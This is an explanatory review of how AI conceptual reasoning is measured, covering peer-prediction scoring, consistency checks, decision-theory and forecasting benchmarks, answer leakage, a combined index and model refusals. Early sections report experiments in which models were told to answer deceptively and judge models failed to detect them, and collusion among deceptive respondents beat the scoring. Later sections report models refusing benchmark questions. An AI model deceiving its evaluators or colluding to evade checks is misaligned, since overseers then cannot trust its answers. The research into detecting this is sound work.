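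The mathematical guarantee assumes that the respondents and the expert share a prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives anyone a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues show that an approximate guarantee holds despite some differences in starting beliefs, provided that there are many respondents and experts drawn from the same population. Neither guarantee covers respondents who agree to lie together.

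The test of the method used about 37,000 questions whose known answers were hidden from the scoring. Across 85 subjects, larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 tended to earn higher scores than smaller ones. The correlation between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but only 0.33 in other subjects. In the humanities it was 0.02. This is discouraging for conceptual questions, although the humanities questions in this test had answer keys and so were not conceptual themselves.

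Peer prediction was better at detecting deception. Qiu and colleagues instructed some models to give deceptive answers and compared peer prediction with asking a judge model to rate each answer. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings were worse than random guesses at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert too weak to answer a question relies heavily on S's answer, so a misleading answer harms the expert's predictions more and lowers S's score more.

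This protection depends on how many respondents are deceptive. In one experiment with four respondents, deceptive answers earned less than honest ones when one respondent was deceptive, but more when two or three were. With a smaller expert, deceptive answers earned less when one or two respondents were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

The same problem can arise without collusion, because models learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same mistakes. For example, Claude Opus 4 gave a high rating to the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument, which mistakes a report of her moral belief for a moral claim. If most models made this error, another model that also made it would help the expert predict their answers. A model that recognized the error might help less, and so receive a smaller reward for a better answer.

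### What an inconsistency shows

A model can pass consistency tests and still be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. A model that is certain that logical positivism is true, and accepts everything that follows from it, is just as coherent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can also satisfy the rules about negation and paraphrase by answering 50% to everything. A test that rewards only consistency would therefore favour a model that always answers 50% over one that usually gives good answers but sometimes contradicts itself. The same danger arises when researchers train a model on whichever of its own answers fit together best.

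Failing a consistency check is more informative than passing one. If a model gives A a probability of 30% and "A and B" 40%, at least one of the numbers is unreliable, even if nobody can tell which. Cooper and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust a model's reasoning by default on a set of questions where its answers conflict, and that frequent conflicts across conceptual questions are a sign of poor conceptual reasoning. How strong a sign they are depends on what causes them.

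Sometimes a model's answers are inconsistent because of how the tester obtains the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When they calculated the answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word, the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write down a probability, it rejected both in only 10 pairs but accepted both in 47. The two methods showed opposite biases in the same model.

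Irrelevant remarks can also change the answers. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and the effect was much larger when the user said "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Randomness explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers stayed the same whenever the researchers repeated a question. The model was also more than three times as incoherent about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead as about the next day's return. The researchers could measure this without waiting for the outcomes.

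Conflicting preferences may also come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, much as Condorcet's three voters each have a consistent ranking but together produce a circular one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of items, including people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS-20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, one ranking with random errors could not explain such cycles, and they persisted when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better.

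Chawla and colleagues suggest that models may reflect the differing values of the many people who wrote their training text. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models also seemed to mix several rankings when judging which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. There is only one correct ranking of half-lives, so at least some of the models' rankings must be wrong. On moral dilemmas, a thoughtful person might be able to defend each ranking. But someone who asks for advice once gets an answer based on only one of them, and can't tell that the model might have given the opposite advice if asked again.

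## What can be learned from related questions that do have answers?

A model can be consistent and still be wrong, so testers also want questions whose answers they can mark right or wrong. Conceptual questions often have related questions of this kind. For example, testers can work out what a theory of rational choice recommends in a particular case, even though they can't look up which theory is correct. They can also score forecasts for next month long before they can score forecasts for 2100. These questions are useful as proxies only if a model that does well on them also tends to reason well on questions without known answers.

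### Decision problems with definite answers

DTBench, a benchmark by Cooper and colleagues, covers decisions that involve predictions or copies of the decider. Its main part has 407 multiple-choice questions that test ability. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the great majority of them, and Emery Cooper independently checked them all.

An invented example shows how such a question can have a right answer. A program and its near copy run on separate computers and can't communicate. Each can either keep $100 or have $300 sent to the other. In past trials, whichever choice one made, the other made the same choice 90% of the time.

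| | The copy gives | The copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **The program gives** | $300 | $0 |
| **The program keeps** | $400 | $100 |

The program ends up with $100 more if it keeps, whatever the copy does. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act brings about, therefore recommends keeping. Evidential decision theory treats the program's choice as evidence of what the copy does, and recommends the act with the highest expected payoff on that evidence. A program that gives can expect 0.9 × $300, or $270, while one that keeps can expect $100 + 0.1 × $300, or $130, so this theory recommends giving.

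A tester could also ask how often the two programs must agree for evidential decision theory to recommend giving. If they agree with probability *p*, giving is worth $300*p* and keeping is worth $100 + $300(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds, so the programs must agree more than two-thirds of the time. Supporters of both theories should give this answer, because it follows from the description of the case. They disagree only about what the program ought to do, which is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues exclude their separate set of 130 questions about models' attitudes in decision theory from the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

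A low score on the ability questions is a bad sign. If the copy were exact and always made the same choice, the program could never receive $400, and a model that misses this would give poor advice on how AI systems should deal with copies of themselves. A high score is weaker evidence of good conceptual reasoning. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answers 98% of the questions correctly, yet even the best models score well below the estimated ceiling for rating arguments in LMCA. Working out what follows from a decision problem is evidently easier for models than judging arguments as experts do.

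### Forecasts that come due within months

Forecasting offers a much larger supply of questions with answers, and AI systems have improved at it quickly. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. The Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* described an earlier round in which the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. The Institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

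Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest with fresh human forecasts. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") competes against the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. If *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened, the bots score 100 × ln(*b*/*h*). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each contest:

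| Contest | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of 1%, far too small to distinguish from luck. The best human forecasters may still be ahead, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus competition, a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026 and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build the bots.

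In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from July 2024. The forecasters seldom updated them and worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The Institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment for the age of these forecasts becomes less reliable with time.

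Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. On questions where ForecastBench supplied the market price, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, and found none that beat the supplied price by more than luck could explain. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price. Copying matters a great deal if forecasting is meant as a proxy for reasoning about the far future, because no well-informed market price exists for the state of the world in 2100.

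### When the answers leak

Live contests take months, so researchers often run a backtest, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. But the model may have read about those events. Suppose a model using only what people knew before an election would have given the eventual winner a 60% chance, for a squared error of 0.16. If it has read the result and gives 95%, the error falls to 0.0025, although the model is no better at forecasting. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tries to estimate the average size of this effect by comparing questions that resolved before the end of a model's training data with those that resolved afterwards.

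Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge whether something they know dates from before or after a given day. The paper proposes a program that breaks a model's reasoning into separate claims and keeps only those it can verify are from before that day.

Search engines leak answers too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became a major subject of debate only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. At least one claim that AI had matched superforecasters rested on a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system had a Brier score of 0.108 against the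 superforecasters' 0.111. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. They also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers, especially over long periods. If someone builds a backtest in 2026 from resolved questions, it can include "Will a person walk on Mars by 2040?" only if the answer is already yes. *Pitfalls* therefore recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. To test 20-year forecasts now, researchers would need questions from 2006 or earlier and a model that had read nothing written since. They could train such a model on old text, but it would not be the model whose judgement they wanted to assess.

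### From months to decades

The questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* all resolved between January and May 2026. One was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. In the instructions for its own bots, Metaculus reminds them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

This is good advice for short-term questions but may be bad for long-term ones. Suppose some state of affairs has a 1% chance of ending each month. A forecaster who predicts no change over three months will be right 97% of the time. But the chance that the same state of affairs lasts 50 years is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about one in 400. The AI sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study tended to assume slow change, and a contest over a few months can't show whether they are right about the century. Accuracy in the Institute's earlier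 tournament also hasn't so far favoured either side's view of long-term risk.

Some human forecasts about AI are old enough to check. In a survey described in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk judged that, on the broadest summary, their predictions had been "just right", neither too fast nor too slow.

More recent forecasts greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026.

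| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
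| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of seven, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even that summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one by the end of the year.

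A record like this will contain too many underestimates if it is tallied before the deadlines. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain score by December, results in April can show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until December has passed. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but in October it was too early to count it as a miss. This bias can't explain a miss as large as 32% against 94%. But most of the misses happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large error than to several independent ones.

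Forecasters were also more accurate about the nearer future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Near-term forecasters can also learn from their mistakes, a chance that people forecasting the next century don't get. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected two mistakes in late 2025, including not expecting the faster trend since 2024 to continue.

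A model that does well on ordinary forecasting questions may not do well on other types, even over short periods. Policymakers often want conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that models were significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. Causal questions are harder still to score, because researchers can't observe the same city both with and without the cut. The Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what happens. It hopes that the gap in difficulty between ordinary and causal forecasts is similar in the game and in the real world.

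### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments is closer to the judgements that AI researchers make. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Half the changes were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. The same models made the changes, and five models predicted the new scores without seeing them.

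The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). If the predictions and results follow a bell curve, always running the experiment it ranked highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from running the best one.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But any sensible forecaster with limited information will make predictions that are less extreme than the results. The published figures imply that, for a given prediction by Opus 5.5, the real change was on average only about 80% as large, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

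The differences between tasks matter more for the use of proxies. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on a task that used tables of data and 0.02 on one that involved classifying leaves, so anyone who had tested it only on the first would have badly overestimated it on the second. The comparison between models was more stable, since Opus 5.5 did better than Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, on every task. Proxy results may therefore be a better guide to which of two models is stronger than to how far anyone can rely on either.

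### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, has proposed using questions that have known answers to choose a way of reasoning about those that don't. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or general rules for forming beliefs. The rules might differ in whether they give more weight to intuitions about particular cases or to general principles, and in how much they favor a simple theory over one that fits the data more closely. The developers would test the systems in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the best performers the questions whose answers nobody can check, and trust what they say.

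The plan doesn't require anyone to judge a philosophical argument, which makes it attractive if the systems reason better than any human judge. It does assume that a way of reasoning that works in one field will work in another. Developers could test part of this assumption by choosing the best constitution on mathematics and physics alone, then checking whether it also wins at forecasting. (Whether training a model on mathematics and code improves its philosophy is a related question.)

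In Todd's results, superforecasters, who earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. Someone who had chosen forecasters by their record on elections and wars would therefore have chosen badly for AI, even though both subjects have checkable answers. A contest can also reward a rule for reasons that don't apply to other questions. For example, a system that always bet on the status quo might do well on three-month questions, and its developers would then be too confident in its forecasts for the next century.

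Bentham's Bulldog raises the deeper objection that reaching the right answer in ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions. Suppose two systems reason in the same way about everything except morality. One starts from the intuition that enough mild headaches can be worse than one person's agony, and the other from the intuition that no number can be. They will prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, so no contest on checkable questions can distinguish them. Such contests can select for a moral intuition only if it happens to correlate with something else that affects the scores.

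In reply, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the training that makes a system superintelligent may also give it mostly accurate intuitions. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't. This is plausible for errors that also show up elsewhere. A system that treated a million deaths as hardly different from a thousand would probably make poor forecasts about epidemics, and the contest would expose it. But neither system in the headache example has trouble with large numbers. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several of the best systems, in the hope that their errors cancel out. That would help if the errors were unrelated, but not if all the systems had learned the same mistaken intuition from human writing.

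Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* proposes something similar but more modest. A forecasting benchmark would certify a method of reasoning, which AI systems could then use on controversial subjects. If asked how to vote, a system would predict what each candidate's presidency would be like, and the voter would decide which outcome is better. This avoids the problem of starting intuitions, because the voter makes the moral judgement. The proposal still requires trust in predictions that go well beyond the benchmark. The blog's author asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He continued to support such a treaty because he thought the question was probably too unlike those on which the forecasters had proved themselves, but he admitted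 that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

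## How well do current models do on these measures?

The best language models judge conceptual arguments far better than chance, but not yet as well as experts. Their scores have risen steadily since late 2024, but models also improved at almost everything else over that period, so it is hard to tell whether the scores reflect a separate ability or general progress. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to improve conceptual reasoning ahead of other skills.

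### The first ranking

For the 2025 version of LMCA, Cooper and colleagues compared 42 models on 856 pairs of critiques of 255 positions. They used the weighted pairwise ranking error, which penalises a model for putting two critiques of the same position in the wrong order. These are some of the results:

| Model | Date of version | Error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 | ± 0.016 |
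| o3-pro | June 2025 | 0.083 | ± 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.090 | ± 0.017 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 | ± 0.020 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 | ± 0.021 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 | ± 0.024 |
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 0.152 | ± 0.024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.158 | ± 0.024 |
| Random ratings | | 0.173 | ± 0.016 |

GPT-5's error was a little under half that of random ratings. Its margin of error overlaps those of the next nine models, so the exact order at the top means little. The change over time is clearer. OpenAI's models, which are all those in the table except Claude Opus 4.1, hardly improved between November 2023 and August 2024, but their error fell by almost half over the following year.

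Newer and larger models generally did better, and their ranking resembled the one on general tests. The exceptions were small. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower error than its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cooper and colleagues had thought stronger models might not do better, because companies train models to please their users, which could make them too lenient toward weak arguments, and because safety training could make them less likely to question widely accepted ideas.

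The order changed more when Cooper and colleagues switched to the custom weighted loss, which compares the ratings themselves. GPT-5 still came first, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 12th of 42 on the ranking error to 24th of 29 on the custom loss, while GPT-5 nano, a small model, rose from 29th to 11th. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have ordered the critiques sensibly but rated them all too generously. GPT-5 nano's usual rating may simply have been close to the experts'.

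Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.9 overall, although the experts thought it almost worthless. According to the critique, the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". In its chain of thought, the model wrote that the premise "describes what someone believes", which is why the critique fails. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content", called this a well-known fallacy and gave the critique full marks for correctness. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. The model seems to have recognised a familiar objection without checking whether it applied.

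### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined their three tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the score, and ACCoRD and the ability questions of DTBench for 20% each. On the index, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score on every test. Noise in the human ratings limits even a perfect respondent to about 85 on LMCA, so the ceiling for the whole index is about

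0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1, about 17 points below the ceiling. DTBench probably accounts for very little of that gap. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly, and Epoch AI reports that random guessing gets 40% right. If the index rescales the percentages linearly, with random guessing at 0, 98% becomes (98 − 40)/(100 − 40), or about 97 out of 100. A model that did as well as Fable 5 would lose less than one index point on DTBench, and the rest of its shortfall would come from rating arguments and staying consistent.

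Combined scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to approach their ceiling around August 2027, but they are very uncertain about when ACCoRD scores will. DTBench can add almost nothing more to the combined score, so the score can keep rising at the same rate only if models improve faster on the other two tests. The group plans to add new tests, drop those that have become too easy and perhaps change the weights. After such a change, scores from 2026 and 2027 would be comparable only if the older models were rescored in the same way.

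The August comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. A slightly later result comes from METR, which tests what AI systems can do without human help. In September 2026, Anthropic published METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available to the public with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1. METR gave the model three tasks: LMCA, an open-ended research project, and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Mythos 5.1 generally did better than public models, particularly in the training contest, where progress is easy to measure. METR still rated it below expert level on LMCA and the research project, the two tasks that required the most judgement. METR's statement includes no LMCA score, so nobody can place the result on the index.

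### Weights, refusals and substitute answers

Models with quite different strengths can have almost the same total. Take two invented models, both with 97 on DTBench:

| | LMCA | ACCoRD | Index (60/20/20) | Index with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 72 | 55 | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| Model Y | 66 | 72 | 73.4 | 78.3 |

Model X is slightly ahead under the index's actual weights, but Model Y would be well ahead if the three tests counted equally. It makes sense to give LMCA the most weight, because it is the only one of the three that tests whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one. But this weighting makes the index depend heavily on the judgement of LMCA's main rater, Emery Cooper. Someone who mainly wants advice that doesn't change from one conversation to the next might reasonably prefer Model Y.

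A model's score also depends on how the tester treats refusals. GPT-4 refused to answer 18% of the ACCoRD items fully, and Cooper and colleagues mark its score as based on partial data. Suppose a model refuses 18% of the items and satisfies the constraint in 60% of the others. Its score is 60 if the tester leaves out the refusals and 49 if the tester counts them as failures. With a weight of 20%, this choice changes the index by about two points, as much as the margin of error on Opus 5's score.

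Fable 5 also refused some questions, and Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers to those instead. Many users get a similar mix, because when a Fable model declines a question, Anthropic's products often pass it to another Claude model. But the score then partly reflects Opus 5's performance. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an extreme example, in which the company Vals AI had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused. With this help, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions and ranked second. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to 55.56% and its rank to 94th.

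Across all of Vals AI's tests, the same choice made hardly any difference (75.14% against 74.92%) because Fable 5's refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. The substitution's effect on its conceptual reasoning score depends on how often it refused.

Substitute answers can lower a score on ACCoRD even if the substitute is a good model. Suppose Fable 5 gives a 30% probability to the claim that fish feel pain, but refuses to say how likely it is that fish feel pain and angling is therefore wrong. If Opus 5 answers the second question with 40%, the two answers conflict, although each model might be consistent by itself. A tester can avoid this by having the substitute answer every question in the item. The problem is milder on LMCA, where mixing two models' ratings can weaken the correlation with the experts if one model rates critiques more generously, even when both rank the critiques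 correctly.

### Is it a separate ability?

Cooper and colleagues report some evidence that the index does more than rank models by general capability, which existing tests already do. Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other tests in August 2026, but each company had another model that scored higher on the index.

The Anthropic example is weak because Fable 5 and Opus 5 are close to level in general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while Fable 5 scored 60 with substitute answers. Anthropic's own general index also puts Opus 5 slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, by 160.73 to 159.46, though the margins overlap almost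 completely. A lead over Fable 5 in conceptual reasoning is therefore roughly what one would expect if the conceptual reasoning index measured only general ability.

The Google and Meta examples might be more informative, but chance could produce them too. When a company has several models of similar strength, its top-scoring model will often differ from test to test, especially when the scores have margins of about two points. The examples would be more convincing if the same models did unexpectedly well again on new arguments that other experts had rated.

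Benchmarks usually rank AI models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. Sorting the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects did not reveal separate abilities, as the typical correlation was 0.68 within a category and 0.79 across categories. A test of conceptual reasoning could therefore correlate strongly with general ability and still be no more redundant than most benchmarks.

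The trends are also similar. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index began rising steadily at about the same time. This could be because both indexes measure the same thing, or because they measure different things that companies were improving together.

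METR's result for Mythos 5.1 is better evidence of a difference, because it concerns the strengths of a single model. The model was unusually strong where it could measure its own progress and weaker than experts where it had to rely on judgement. An Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression. This suggests that companies can improve some abilities much faster than others. But the open-ended research project showed the same weakness as LMCA, so models may lag in judgement generally, not only in assessing philosophical arguments.

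Correlations between models' scores can't show whether someone could improve conceptual reasoning separately from other abilities. Across a whole school, for example, reading and arithmetic scores correlate strongly because both rise with age, but extra arithmetic lessons still improve arithmetic much more than reading. The rankings show what happens when companies make their models better at many things at once, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if a company trained a model specifically to judge arguments.

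### The case for improving it first

Cooper and colleagues built the tests partly because they want AI systems to become good at conceptual reasoning early. They expect that once models can work on reducing AI risk as well as human experts can, AI systems may produce far more of this work than people could alone. Much of it is conceptual, such as deciding how to govern AI or how to keep AI systems out of disastrous conflicts with one another. The outcome may then depend heavily on whether models match experts at this work before they acquire dangerous abilities. Proposals to speed up beneficial skills relative to others are called *differential acceleration*.

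Suppose that, on current trends, AI systems will be able to do most safety research in 48 months but will become dangerous in 42. Safety researchers would then get this help six months too late. Imagine that extra work on conceptual reasoning brings the help forward by a year:

| Effect on dangerous abilities | Help arrives | Danger arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 36 | Month 42 | Help comes 6 months early |
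| 4 months sooner | Month 36 | Month 38 | Help comes 2 months early |
| 12 months sooner | Month 36 | Month 30 | Help comes 6 months late |

In the last case the work gains nothing, and everyone has a year less to prepare in other ways. The plan therefore requires the work to speed up safety research by more than it speeds up the danger, and by enough to make up for the lost time. Conceptual reasoning doesn't have to be completely separate from other abilities for this to happen. In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues say only that the skills chosen for this treatment should "perhaps" not be closely tied to general capabilities.

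Some evidence suggests that the connection is close. METR suspects that Mythos 5.1 could not fully automate AI research, partly because much of that research requires foresight and judgement with little feedback, and the model is still below expert level at this. If training in conceptual reasoning improved that kind of judgement, it could also speed up the development of more capable systems.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 raises a similar concern about weapons. The company found that the model was not good enough to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, partly because it had poor strategic judgement. The model tended to accept a user's framing of a problem instead of challenging it, gave overly optimistic plans, and missed how errors build up over a long project. These findings fit williawa's argument that current systems are safe in large part because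 they are bad at conceptual reasoning. A model that learned to find flaws in arguments about free will might also get better at finding them in plans for a weapon.

People who favour improving conceptual reasoning first can reasonably reply that researchers who want more capable models can make progress with mediocre judgement, because experiments quickly correct their mistakes. Safety researchers often lack such experiments, so the same improvement in conceptual reasoning might help them more. Judgement about a biology project also depends on practical knowledge of laboratories, which a model is unlikely to gain by learning to rate critiques of utilitarianism.

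The reply is plausible, but the existing scores can't show how much larger the gain would be for safety researchers. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on conceptual arguments and another on an equal amount of ordinary material, then compare them on conceptual reasoning, automated AI research and dangerous tasks. If the copy trained on arguments improved mainly on conceptual reasoning, the plan would look much safer. If it improved about equally on all three, the plan would have little advantage over making models generally more capable.

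Models that get better at judging arguments could help people find mistakes in AI-written research, but models that get better at producing persuasive arguments could make those mistakes harder to find. The index currently measures only how well models judge arguments, although Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of how well they produce them.

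## How are models tested on producing conceptual work of their own?

Someone who reads the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument may see straight away that one fails and the other succeeds, but might never have thought of either. Producing a good objection is usually harder than recognising one, just as finding a proof is usually harder than checking it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) note in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that test models' moral competence, that AI developers exploit this difference when they use good checkers to train better writers. But a model can also be better at producing objections than at judging them. It might write ten objections to a theory, one of them excellent, and be unable to tell which.

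It also takes more labor to test models on producing conceptual work than on judging it. LMCA's experts rated each critique in advance, and researchers can compare any number of models' ratings with theirs. When models write their own critiques, someone has to rate the new texts each time.

### Using old ratings to judge new arguments

Cooper and colleagues use a judge model to rate new critiques. Suppose a position in LMCA already has three critiques with expert ratings, and model A writes a fourth. Model B, the judge, reads the rubric, the three earlier critiques and their ratings, and then rates the new one. They report that the judge's ratings are fairly accurate, but they haven't yet added this test to the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

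The rated examples help model B avoid known mistakes. A judge that has read the experts' low rating of the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument is less likely to overrate a new critique with the same flaw. The examples help less when model A makes a point unlike any of them, although researchers would most like to get new points from a model. Positions also have 2.6 rated critiques on average, so many have fewer than three.

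A model can score well on this test without having an original idea, because the rubric doesn't penalize an objection for being familiar. The model could simply repeat the standard objection from a textbook. A familiar objection is still useful to someone who hasn't heard it.

Random errors by the judge matter less than consistent ones. Suppose model B's rating of a single critique is typically off by 0.2, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 400 positions, the error in the average shrinks to about 0.2/√400, or 0.01. But if model B gives an extra 0.05 to anything written in a confident, technical style, the average for a model that writes this way stays 0.05 too high, however many positions the researchers add.

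### The counterexample game

Drucker and Mahowald measured how much a judge model's verdicts on new philosophical work differ from people's. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "a friend is a person you like who also likes you." A model then described a realistic case that the definition would get wrong, and a second model, or another copy of the first, revised the definition to handle that case. Its instructions were not to change the subject or merely list exceptions.

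In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs for ten rounds, with six separate runs per concept. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The two versions together produced 7,200 counterexamples and the same number of revisions.

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students each judged the same 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the first version. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60%. Across the 300 comparisons between a person's verdict and the model's, the two disagreed in 108, and in 96 of those the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

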